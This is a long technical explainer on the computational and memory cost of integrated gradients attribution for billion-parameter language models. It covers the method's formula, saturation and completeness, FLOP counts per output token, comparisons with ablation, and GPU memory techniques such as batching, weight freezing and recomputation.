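# The computational cost of integrated gradients on billion-parameter generative models

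## What integrated gradients computes and why one gradient is not enough

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to one number that the network computed. In an image classifier, the parts are pixels and the number is the score of a label. In a language model, the parts are short pieces of text called tokens, and the number is usually the probability of a particular next token, or its logarithm. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to two image models, two text models and a chemistry model. Economists know the underlying formula as the Aumann–Shapley method, a 1974 rule for dividing the cost of a project among the people whose demands caused it.

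IG requires no retraining or changes to the network, but it does require many gradients for each explanation. Computing them took a modest amount of work on the networks of 2017. In a text generator with billions of parameters, every gradient takes a lot of computation, and each word of the answer is a separate prediction with its own explanation.

### Tokens, passes and gradients

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to everything that could come next, given the text so far. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.33. To generate text, software repeatedly picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the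 model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. S is the number of tokens in the prompt, which is the text the user supplies. T is the number of output tokens, which the model generates, and P is the number of parameters, which are the numerical weights set by training.

The model represents each token in its vocabulary as an embedding, a vector of d numbers learned in training. In large models, d is in the thousands. A forward pass is one evaluation of the model, in which a stack of layers turns the input embeddings into a raw score, or logit, for every vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. An attribution explains a single number, so the user must choose one, called the attribution target. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian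 and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of a token given everything before it, which is also the usual choice for integrated gradients. Some researchers use the token's logit instead.

The gradient of the target has one entry for every coordinate of every embedding. Each entry is the slope of the target in that coordinate, which is how fast the target changes when the coordinate changes a little. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one backward pass. It starts at the target and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings, reusing intermediate results from the forward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one backward pass covers every input position. A long prompt therefore needs no more backward passes than a short one, though each pass takes longer. But a backward pass computes the gradient of only one target,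 so computing a gradient for each coordinate of a d-dimensional output vector would take d backward passes.

### The formula

Let $x_1, \dots, x_S$ be the embeddings of the prompt tokens, $x$ all of them together, and $F(x)$ the attribution target. IG compares the real input with a baseline $x'$, a neutral input of the same shape. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings made up entirely of zeros. The score of token $i$ is

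$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\,(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on a straight line from the baseline, at 0, to the real input, at 1. All the token embeddings move together, so at 0.5 each one is halfway between its baseline value and its real value. The fraction is the slope of the target in coordinate $j$ of token $i$ at that position. Because $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length one, the integral is the average of this slope along the line. Each term multiplies that average by the factor in front, which is the distance the coordinate travels.

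The outer sum runs over the d dimensions of the embedding, because a single coordinate means nothing to a reader. The sum gives each token one score, which is positive if the token raised the target and negative if it lowered it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) writes the same operation as a dot product between the embedding's difference from the baseline and the averaged gradient. Liu and colleagues instead take the Euclidean length of the vector of d products, which makes every score positive and loses the accounting property proved below.

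One shortcut is to drop the average and use only the slope at the real input, where $\alpha=1$. With a zero baseline, this is gradient × input, and it takes one forward and one backward pass. The case for using IG instead depends on how this shortcut fails.

### A flat function with a large effect

The trouble is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as a flattening of the model's output around the input. A function of one variable is enough to show it. Take the sigmoid

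$$F(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-5)}}$$

with baseline 0 and real input 15. The output climbs from 0.0067 at the baseline to almost exactly 1 at the input, a change of 0.9933. As there is only one input, it must be responsible for the whole change. Yet the curve is flat by the time it gets to 15. Its slope there is 0.000045, and gradient × input yields 15 × 0.000045, or about 0.0007, which is less than a thousandth of the right answer.

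The slopes along the line look quite different:

| Position α | x | Slope of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0285 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.2350 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.0701 |
| 0.7 | 10.5 | 0.0041 |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 0.0002 |

Almost all of the rise happens in the first half. The mean of these five slopes is 0.0676, and multiplying it by the distance of 15 gives 1.013, within about 2 percent of the true change. The exact average slope, 0.0662, gives the true change of 0.9933.

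Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with a function built from the ReLU, a common network component that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Their function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays at 1. Its slope at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient-based score for the input is zero too. They say this violates an axiom they call sensitivity, which requires a feature to receive a nonzero score if the input and baseline differ in only that feature and produce different outputs.

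A single gradient can also overstate the change in output. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation page for Captum, a PyTorch attribution library, uses the example ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), with inputs 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero for both. The output changes by 1. At the real input, the slopes are 1 and −1, so gradient × input gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the function is zero for the first half and has those slopes only in the second. The average slopes are therefore ½ and −½, giving IG scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the actual change of 1.

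Toy functions show that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a forerunner of the IG paper, scaled images down towards a black baseline and measured how far the activations inside an Inception image classifier moved from their values at the full image. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance was below 0.01 whenever α was above 0.6, so the direction of the activation vector hardly changed over the last two fifths of the path.

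The softmax is another source of flatness in language models. If a token has probability p, the slope of its log-probability in its own logit is 1 − p, and the slopes in all the other logits add up to −(1 − p). In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* generates "Charles" and then "Darwin". If "Darwin" has a probability of 0.999 at that point, every gradient that reaches the prompt carries a factor of 0.001, and the book's title gets a tiny score because the evidence for "Darwin" is so strong. This factor is the same for all input tokens, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it distorts the magnitudes of their scores and any comparison between output tokens. Flatness inside the layers can affect one input token more than another, and then it distorts the ranking too.

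### Completeness

In both worked examples the exact IG scores added up to the change in the output. They always do, and the property is called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathrm{IG}_i=F(x)-F(x')$$

The proof takes two lines, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out for a general input. Write $g(\alpha)=F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ for the target as a function of position on the line. The chain rule gives its slope, and the fundamental theorem of calculus adds the slope up:

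$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

$$\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=g(1)-g(0)=F(x)-F(x')$$

The argument requires F to be differentiable along the line, with an integrable gradient. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient is undefined, but the line usually crosses only a finite number of them, and these points do not change the integral.

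With log-probabilities, the total is the log of how many times as probable an output token is under the real prompt as under the baseline. If the scores add up to 3, the real prompt made the token $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. By the same proof, every smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same sum, but different paths can divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a zero baseline. Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller, so IG assigns it the entire change of 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches inputs from baseline to real value one at a time and averages over all orders, assigns ½ to each input. They concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective", but they prove that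 the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

Researchers dispute whether the straight line suits language models, because most points on it do not correspond to text. For example, no token has an embedding halfway between zero and the embedding of "Darwin". Madsen and colleagues object that next-token models never learned to treat zero or padding embeddings as an absence of information. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in masked tokens, so it has a mask embedding that does represent an absence of information, and they start the path there. Liu and colleagues found that gradients near the zero baseline in LLaMA-3.2 were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, regardless of the text. They conclude that path integration made the attributions worse while requiring about 20 times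 as much computation as one gradient.

Their own benchmark supports a weaker claim. It removes the tokens that a method ranks highest and records how far the log-probability of the correct next token falls, so a larger score is better. When they replaced tokens with padding in LLaMA-3.2 3B, on narrative passages, IG scored 0.77 and gradient × input scored 1.32. The two were nearly level in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models. In one test, translation with Gemma-3 4B and zeros as the replacement, IG beat every one-gradient method in the comparison. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to find the tokens that matter for steering a model, compared IG with plain gradients and with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and found IG the most reliable on both language and vision-language models. The saturation argument shows that one gradient can fail badly, but it cannot show that averaging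 gradients along a particular path will do better in a particular model, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### One integral for every output token

The sigmoid's integral can be worked out on paper. For a trained network there is in general no such formula. The exceptions are networks built for the purpose, such as the graph neural networks in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026). Everyone else replaces the integral by a sum over n positions on the line, in the simplest case evenly spaced ones:

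$$\mathrm{IG}_i\approx(x_i-x'_i)^{\top}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_{x_i}F\Big(x'+\tfrac{k}{n}(x-x')\Big)$$

Each position is a step, and each step needs its own gradient, because the gradient at one position does not determine the gradient at the next. With n = 1 and a zero baseline, the sum has a single term, at the real input, and IG reduces to gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 steps for most networks. With finitely many steps, the scores no longer add up exactly, and the size of this error is called the completeness gap.

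A classifier makes one prediction for each input, so one such calculation explains it, but a generator makes T predictions, one for each output token. Pramanik and colleagues give this as one reason why methods designed for models that need a single attribution map do not carry over easily to text generation. The target for output token t is the log-probability of that token given the prompt and the t − 1 output tokens before it. Each target is a different function with a different gradient, and the input grows from S embeddings for the first output token to S + T − 1 for the last.

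In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a neural system that had translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. They attributed the probability of each output token to the English input, which required a separate set of scores for each German token. The scores linked "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and". Explaining each token of a T-token answer separately likewise requires T path integrals, each of which takes n gradients of a model with P parameters.

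## How many forward and backward passes each output token needs

Explaining one output token with n steps takes n forward and n backward passes. A completeness check adds at most two forward passes, one at the baseline and one at the real input.

Attributing all T tokens of an answer takes nT forward passes and nT backward passes. With n = 50 steps and T = 100 output tokens, that is 5,000 of each. A reply in *Integrated Gradients and Text Generation*, a PyTorch forum thread about GPT-2, describes the usual loop of generating one token, attributing it, appending it to the input and starting again.

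The loop fills a table with one row per output token and one column per input token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) divides this table into two regions. The first S columns hold the influence of the prompt on the answer, and the remaining columns hold the influence of earlier output tokens on later ones. Half of the second region is empty because no token can influence the tokens before it.

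### One target for the whole answer

A user who wants to explain the answer as a whole can avoid the table by adding up the log-probabilities before taking any gradient. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use this target for a method of their own:

$$F(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is output token t of an answer that the model has already generated, and $y_{<t}$ are the output tokens before it. A language model predicts the next token at every position of its input, using only the tokens up to that position, so one forward pass over the prompt and answer together gives all T log-probabilities. Their sum is a single number, so one backward pass is enough to differentiate it. IG therefore takes n forward and n backward passes, however long the answer is.

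A prompt token's score for the summed target is exactly the total of its column in the table, because IG is linear. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by an AI safety organisation, lists linearity among IG's properties, meaning that the attribution of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the attributions. The equality holds for any number of steps, as long as every row uses the same baseline and the same positions on the line. The forum reply suggests averaging the per-token scores to explain the whole text. For a 100-token answer, that average is the summed-target score divided by 100, so the loop does about 100 times as many passes as necessary.

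Adding up the rows loses the detail inside each column. A prompt token that scores 2 for one output token and −2 for another gets a total of 0, although it mattered to both. Walker and Ewetz object that adding up the rows treats all output tokens as equally important and ignores indirect influence. In a chain of reasoning, the prompt may affect an intermediate result, which may then affect the conclusion. Their method, CAGE, sets the negative entries of the table to zero, rescales each row to add up to 1 and then follows influence along such chains. Zeroing and rescaling are not linear, so CAGE needs the separate rows and a summed target cannot replace them. Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 percent over adding up the rows.

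To reduce computation, Walker and Ewetz work with sentences instead of tokens, a compromise between explaining one target and explaining T targets. If a 100-token answer has five sentences, a user can sum the log-probabilities within each sentence and explain the five sums, which takes 5n forward and 5n backward passes instead of 100n of each.

### From passes to arithmetic

Most of the work in a forward pass is multiplying activations by weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with P parameters takes about 2P FLOPs per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) uses this estimate and puts the backward pass at about twice as much, for a total of about 6P FLOPs per token in training.

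IG does not need all of that backward pass. For a layer that multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to give Y = XW, backpropagation in training performs two multiplications:

$$\nabla_X=\nabla_Y W^{\top}\qquad\qquad \nabla_W=X^{\top}\nabla_Y$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient of the target with respect to the matrix in the subscript. The first product passes the gradient to the layer below, and the second gives the gradient used to update the weights. Each takes as much computation as the forward multiplication, according to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), and a layer with frozen weights needs only the first. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, likewise gives 2 FLOPs per weight and token for the forward pass, 2 for the input gradient and 2 for the weight gradient.

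IG doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't need their gradients. Its backward pass therefore takes about 2P operations per token, and a whole step takes 4P. Software that computes the weight gradients anyway raises the total to 6P and then discards them. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing a gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function. IG is at the bottom of that range and training is at the top.

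To explain output token t, the model processes S + t − 1 tokens at each step. The costs in FLOPs are then:

| Computation | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Generate the answer | 2P(S + T − 1) |
| IG for output token t | 4nP(S + t − 1) |
| IG for every output token separately | 4nPT(S + (T − 1)/2) |
| IG for the summed target | 4nP(S + T − 1) |

The −1 is there because the model never takes the last output token as input. Generation takes little compute because the model processes each token only once. At every layer, the software stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. The computation for later tokens uses nothing else from earlier ones.

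Dividing the last row by the first gives 2n, so IG with a summed target takes 2n times as much compute as generating the answer. Model size and the lengths of the prompt and answer cancel out. For the full table, the ratio approaches 2nT when the answer is short compared with the prompt.

### What the 2P rule leaves out

The rule counts only multiplications by weights. The attention layers also multiply activations by other activations to compare each token with all the tokens before it, so this work per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at 2 × layers × width × sequence length for a forward pass, where width is the embedding dimension d. *CWM* (2025), which describes a model for code, gives 6 × layers × width × sequence length for the forward and backward passes together.

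Freezing the weights does not reduce this term. In an attention product, both factors are activations that depend on the prompt, so backpropagation must compute gradients for both. An IG step therefore requires 4P plus the full attention term from CWM.

Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For an 8-billion-parameter model of that shape and a sequence of 1,000 tokens, attention adds 0.8 billion FLOPs per token to a base of 32 billion, or about 2.5 percent. Attention equals the base at about 41,000 tokens. Published estimates of the length at which attention equals the rest of the forward pass differ by a factor of two. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* puts it at about six times the width, while the estimate by Kaplan and colleagues implies twelve times. The lower figure comes from counting every pair of tokens, and the higher one from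 counting only pairs in which the second token can attend to the first. Either way, attention adds a negligible amount of compute for a page of text and a large amount for a book or a long reasoning trace.

Including the embedding table in P causes a smaller error in the other direction, because the model looks embeddings up without multiplying by them. In Llama-2 7B, the table has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 2 percent of the parameters.

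### An 8-billion-parameter example

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens and 50 steps, generating the answer takes 2 × 8 billion × 1,099, or about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs. Explaining the first output token alone takes 4 × 50 × 8 billion × 1,000, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about 91 times as much as generating all 100 tokens.

Later output tokens take slightly more compute because the input grows. Over the whole answer, the average input is 1,049.5 tokens long, and the full table takes 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about 9,500 times as many as generating the answer. At 6P FLOPs per token, the same compute would train the model on 3.5 million tokens of text. The summed target takes 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 100 times as many as generation.

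The gap widens with longer answers, because each extra output token adds a row to the table and every row is longer than the one before. With a 5,000-token answer to the same prompt, the table takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, excluding attention. That is 167 times as many FLOPs for an answer 50 times as long. The summed target still takes 100 times as many FLOPs as generation.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this scaling for attribution methods in general. Explaining M tokens in a context of N tokens takes M separate runs, and the time grows as M × N. According to the paper, IG can take over 10 hours for a 5,000-token generation. Models that reason at length before answering routinely produce outputs this long, and tracing an answer back through the reasoning requires rows for the reasoning tokens as well.

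### What the passes can share

Looping over output tokens repeats much of the forward computation. At a given step, the forward pass for output token 100 includes everything in the forward pass for output token 1, because the computation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. One forward pass over the prompt and the whole answer can therefore be used for all T backward passes at that step, so the table takes n forward passes and nT backward passes.

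Sharing works only if each token has the same embedding at a given step in every row. This holds if the output tokens stay fixed at their real embeddings and only the prompt moves. It also holds if the output tokens move along the line with the prompt in every row.

The two versions measure different things. A token that stays fixed gets a score of zero because its distance from the baseline is zero. The fixed version therefore fills only the prompt columns of the table. It also measures what the prompt contributes given the earlier output tokens. After "Charles", a model may assign "Darwin" a high probability even with a blank prompt, so the prompt gets little credit. To score output tokens too, as CAGE requires, the user has to let them move.

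In the example, sharing cuts the forward passes from 5,000 to 50 and the total computation from 1.7 × 10¹⁷ to 8.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The total cannot fall much below half because the backward passes are still needed. HETA, by Pramanik and colleagues, has the same limit. It reuses one forward pass to explain a span of several tokens, but the computation still grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens in the span. Standard software may also run each backward pass over the whole sequence, including later positions where the gradient is zero, which adds about 5 percent in the example.

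Batching reduces running time without reducing the FLOP count. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) handles several attribution targets in a single backward pass by giving each its own slot in the batch, and a user can batch the n steps of a path the same way. A GPU processes one large batch faster than many small ones, but each slot still needs its own multiplications.

Reusing the key-value cache from the original generation does not help. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) explain in *AttriBoT* that the keys and values at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so two inputs can share a cache up to the first token where they differ. On the IG path, the first prompt token changes at every step, which changes all later keys and values. Only the step at α = 1 has the same keys and values as the original generation, and even there the backward pass needs intermediate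 results that the cache does not contain.

The one exception is the fixed block of instructions that chat systems often place before the user's text. If these instructions don't need scores and keep their real embeddings, their keys and values are the same at every step and no gradient has to flow back into them. The software can then compute the keys and values once and reuse them. With 2,000 tokens of instructions ahead of a 1,000-token question, this removes about two thirds of the positions from every pass.

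### Running the derivatives forwards

Backpropagation is the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, which takes one sweep per output (*A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation*, 2018). This suits training, which has one loss and billions of weights. It also suits the summed target, which is a single output, but the full table has T outputs and so needs T sweeps.

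Forward mode works in the other direction, carrying the effect of a small input change up through the layers alongside the ordinary activations. One pass gives the response of every output to that change. For IG, the change is a prompt token's difference from its baseline embedding, so each step gives the dot product of that difference with the gradient for all T output tokens at once. Averaging over the steps gives one complete column of the table.

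Filling the table this way takes nS forward-mode passes instead of nT backward passes. Both kinds take about 2P FLOPs per token, since the movement goes through the same weight matrices. A movement of token i cannot affect earlier positions, so a careful implementation skips them. With that saving, the two modes need the same compute when the prompt and answer are equally long, and reverse mode needs less when the prompt is longer, as it usually is. In the example, forward mode needs about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, five to six times as many as reverse mode with shared forward passes.

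Forward mode becomes attractive when the user wants scores for a few large parts of the prompt. If the 1,000 tokens form 20 sentences, forward mode can move all the tokens in a sentence together, and the sentence's score is exactly the sum of its tokens' IG scores. Each step then takes 20 forward-mode passes for the whole table, compared with 100 backward passes.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses this idea on image classifiers to measure how much a patch of the image contributes through each neuron of an internal layer. Computing the gradient of every neuron with respect to every pixel took a lot of computation, which the paper attributes to software designed for many inputs and one output. The paper instead moves the patch slightly along the path, reruns the lower part of the network, and takes the difference between the layer's two outputs. Two forward evaluations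 per step then give the patch's effect on all the neurons in the layer.

### Integrated gradients or ablation

Ablation uses no derivatives. It removes one token from the prompt, or replaces it with a neutral one, and records how far the log-probability of the answer falls. In *AttriBoT*, Liu and colleagues count one forward pass for the full context and one more for each part removed. Scoring 1,000 prompt tokens therefore takes 1,001 forward passes and no backward passes. Each pass gives the log-probabilities of all T output tokens, so producing the full table takes no more passes than producing the sum.

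Ablation can also use a cache. Removing token 600 leaves tokens 1 to 599 unaffected, and the software can keep their keys and values. Liu and colleagues put the saving at about half. In the 8-billion-parameter example, the options compare as follows:

| Computation | Forward passes | Backward passes | FLOPs | Multiple of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, summed target | 50 | 50 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 100 |
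| Ablation with cache | 1,001, mostly partial | 0 | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ | 550 |
| Ablation without cache | 1,001 | 0 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 |
| IG, full table, shared forward passes | 50 | 5,000 | 8.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4,800 |
| IG, full table, separate runs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9,500 |

IG needs less compute than ablation to explain the answer as a whole, but more to explain each output token separately. One IG step takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so with a summed target, n steps of IG are equivalent to about 2n forward passes, while ablation takes S + 1 for a prompt of S tokens. At 50 steps, IG needs less compute for prompts of more than about 100 tokens, or about 140 if ablation uses a cache and the answer has 100 tokens. At 300 steps, the upper end of the range that the original IG paper suggested, the threshold without a cache is about 600 tokens. For the full table of a 100-token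 answer at 50 steps, even with shared forward passes, IG needs less compute only if the prompt exceeds about 5,000 tokens, or about 10,000 if ablation uses a cache.

Ablation and integrated gradients (IG) can give different scores for the same prompt. If a prompt states the same fact twice, removing either statement may not change the output, so ablation scores both near zero. IG varies both statements together, and its scores add up to the total change in output. However, ablation keeps the input closer to real text.

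A reader of the Apollo Research post asked whether IG was "strictly slower than an ablation to a baseline". A respondent agreed that it was for a single interaction, where ablation needs one forward pass and IG needs a backward pass at every step, but argued that IG can be faster for many interactions. For all the connections between two layers with d features each, the respondent counted d² forward passes for ablation and d × n forward and backward passes for IG with n steps. By that count, ablation needs 16.8 million forward passes for layers of width 4,096, about 41 times as many passes as IG with 50 steps.

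The d² figure applies only when the researcher patches each connection separately and measures the effect on the model's loss. If measuring the effect on the next layer's features is enough, ablation needs only d forward passes, because removing one feature shows its effect on all d of them at once. Ablation is then faster than IG at any number of steps. Prompts and output tokens resemble this simpler case, since one forward pass on an ablated prompt gives all T log-probabilities. The table therefore takes S + 1 forward passes rather than S × T. IG has no general advantage when there are many interactions to measure; its advantage comes from summing the outputs before differentiating.

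*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of a very large number of internal features on one number, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of "is" and "are". Gradients do best in this situation because exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every feature, while a one-gradient approximation covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. The researchers chose IG with 10 steps because it was more accurate in the early layers, and noted that this was feasible because their models were small. Pythia-70M, the language model in their main experiments, has about one hundredth as many parameters as the model in the example above.

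Applying integrated gradients to features in several layers takes extra computation that grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network, because features in different layers depend on each other and need separate paths. Prompt token embeddings all enter at the bottom of the network and don't depend on each other, so one path covers the whole prompt.

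## Memory and running time on real hardware

In the 8-billion-parameter example, explaining a 100-token answer with a summed target takes 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which a data-centre GPU can do in less than a minute. Memory is the more common obstacle. A GPU works on data held in its own memory, which ranges from 8 GB on a cheap graphics card to 141 GB on NVIDIA's H200. If a run needs more memory than the GPU has, it usually stops with an error.

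Most of the memory in an IG run goes to the weights, the activations and the logits. The weights take the same space regardless of the number of steps. At two bytes each, 8 billion 16-bit weights take 16 GB. Generating text takes little more memory than the weights. In a model with the shape of Llama-2 7B, the key-value cache for 1,099 tokens adds about 0.6 GB, so the example model can generate its answer on a 24 GB card. But running 50 steps of IG on the 1,000-token prompt as a single batch takes about 250 GB, because each step has its own activations and logits.

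### Activations kept for the backward pass

When a model only generates text, the software can discard a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. Backpropagation needs them again, starting from the last layer, so the software has to keep the results of every layer until the backward pass reaches it. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up what one layer of a GPT-style model keeps, in bytes:

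$$\text{activation memory per layer}=s\,b\,h\left(34+\frac{5\,a\,s}{h}\right)$$

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences in the batch, and h is the width of the model, which equals the embedding dimension d. The letter a stands for the number of attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each compare the tokens differently.

The first term is the 34 bytes that a layer stores for each coordinate of each token's embedding. Attention uses 11 of these bytes, mostly for the queries, keys and values that it compares and combines. The MLP, a small network that follows attention in each layer and is four times as wide in the middle as at its ends, uses another 19. The remaining 4 bytes hold the inputs of two normalisation operations. The second term comes from the attention matrices. Each head has a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens, and the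 layer stores several versions of it, which take a total of 5 bytes per pair for each head.

The example model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, and its input is 1,000 tokens long. The first term comes to 139 MB per layer, or about 4.5 GB for the whole model. The attention matrices add 5.1 GB if the software stores them. These figures are for one step. For a batch of 50 steps (b = 50), the activations take about 223 GB without the attention matrices and 479 GB with them.

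The formula describes an older kind of layer, used in GPT-3. It includes dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Llama models don't use dropout, and a user would switch it off for an explanation anyway. Without it, the formula's 34 falls to 32 and its 5 falls to 2. But Llama's MLP has three weight matrices instead of two and produces more intermediate results. Counting the same way for Llama-2 7B gives about 37 bytes instead of 34, so 4.5 GB is a slight underestimate for that model. Libraries that run some operations in 32-bit precision need more memory.

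### Logits for positions that nobody reads

A language model normally produces a logit for every vocabulary entry at every position in its input. With 50 steps, 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the 6.4 billion logits take 12.8 GB in 16-bit numbers and twice that in 32-bit numbers. To explain the first output token, IG needs only the logits at the last position, which take 13 MB in 16-bit numbers for all 50 steps. The summed target for a 100-token answer uses 100 positions, or about 1.3 GB.

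Software can avoid wasting memory on unneeded logits by selecting the required positions before the final multiplication that produces them. This also saves arithmetic, because the computation skips the output matrix at almost every position. That matrix has 128,000 × 4,096 weights, about 7 percent of the model.

Korthikanti and colleagues treated the logits as negligible, which was reasonable because their models had a vocabulary of 51,200 and layers up to six times as wide as those in the example. With a larger vocabulary and narrower layers, 16-bit logits take up about 6 percent of the activation memory, and the share grows when the user reduces the activations by other means. According to *IG-Lens* (2026), which applies a variant of IG to trace how a token's probability builds up from layer to layer, the array of logits is that method's only practical overhead.

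### Smaller batches

The simplest way to reduce memory use is to run fewer steps at a time. IG only needs the sum of the gradients, so the software can process ten steps, add their gradients to a running total, discard everything else and continue with the next ten. The number of FLOPs stays the same, and the result differs only by rounding. On an 80 GB GPU, the weights leave about 64 GB free, enough to run around 12 steps of the example at once, so the 50 steps take five batches. Running one step at a time needs about 21 GB, including the weights.

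Users can run into this problem without knowing that a batch exists. In *Gradient memory Issue*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user whose IG run had run out of memory on an A100 asked what batch size had to do with explaining a single input. Someone replied that the library was probably evaluating 50 points between the baseline and the input at once, and that the user could either lower the number of steps or set a smaller internal batch size. Setting a smaller internal batch size is better, because taking fewer steps makes the integral less accurate. The user had also tried switching off gradient recording, which saves memory in ordinary text generation, but this made no difference because IG needs gradients and the library turns recording back on.

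### Freezing the weights

In a layer that computes Y = XW, the software keeps the input X only to compute the weight gradients, so it doesn't need to keep X when the weights are frozen.

Inputs of this kind account for 14 of the 34 bytes in the formula. Without them or dropout, the example needs 2.4 to 2.6 GB per step, depending on how the software computes attention, instead of 4.5 GB. The saving in a Llama-style layer is closer to 30 percent, because its MLP needs more of its intermediate results for other purposes.

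The weights have to be frozen before the forward pass, because PyTorch decides during that pass what to store for the backward pass. The input embeddings must still require a gradient, or there will be nothing to differentiate. Freezing the weights has no drawback for IG, and it also prevents PyTorch from accidentally computing weight gradients, which would take another 16 GB.

### Recomputing activations

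A more drastic method is to keep only the input of each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software runs that layer forwards again to recompute its activations, then discards them after use. This reduces the 34 bytes to 2. In the example, a step then stores about 0.26 GB, plus 0.14 GB of working space for the layer the software is recomputing. All 50 steps fit on one 80 GB GPU as a single batch, even with the full array of logits.

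Recomputation requires a second forward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues observed that it lengthened their training runs by 30 to 40 percent, and NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a page of documentation for its training software, gives the extra computation as 30 percent per layer. The proportion is higher for IG with frozen weights, because the extra forward pass increases the arithmetic of each step by half, compared with a third in training.

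IG can always process its steps one at a time without extra arithmetic, whereas training often requires large batches. Recomputing whole layers therefore makes sense for IG mainly when a single step does not fit in GPU memory, which can happen with a long input. It is a poor way to fit 50 steps into one batch, because the larger batch would have to perform 50 percent more FLOPs per second to offset the recomputation.

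A version that needs less computation recomputes only the attention matrices, which take up a lot of memory but require little arithmetic. For GPT-3 with 2,048 tokens, Korthikanti and colleagues calculate that this cuts activation memory by 70 percent and increases FLOPs by 2.7 percent.

### Memory-efficient attention

FlashAttention and similar programs never store a complete attention matrix. They compute it in small tiles, use each tile immediately and reuse the space for the next one. During the backward pass they compute the tiles again. Recomputing them adds a little arithmetic, but the programs are often faster than ordinary attention because they move less data in and out of the GPU's main memory.

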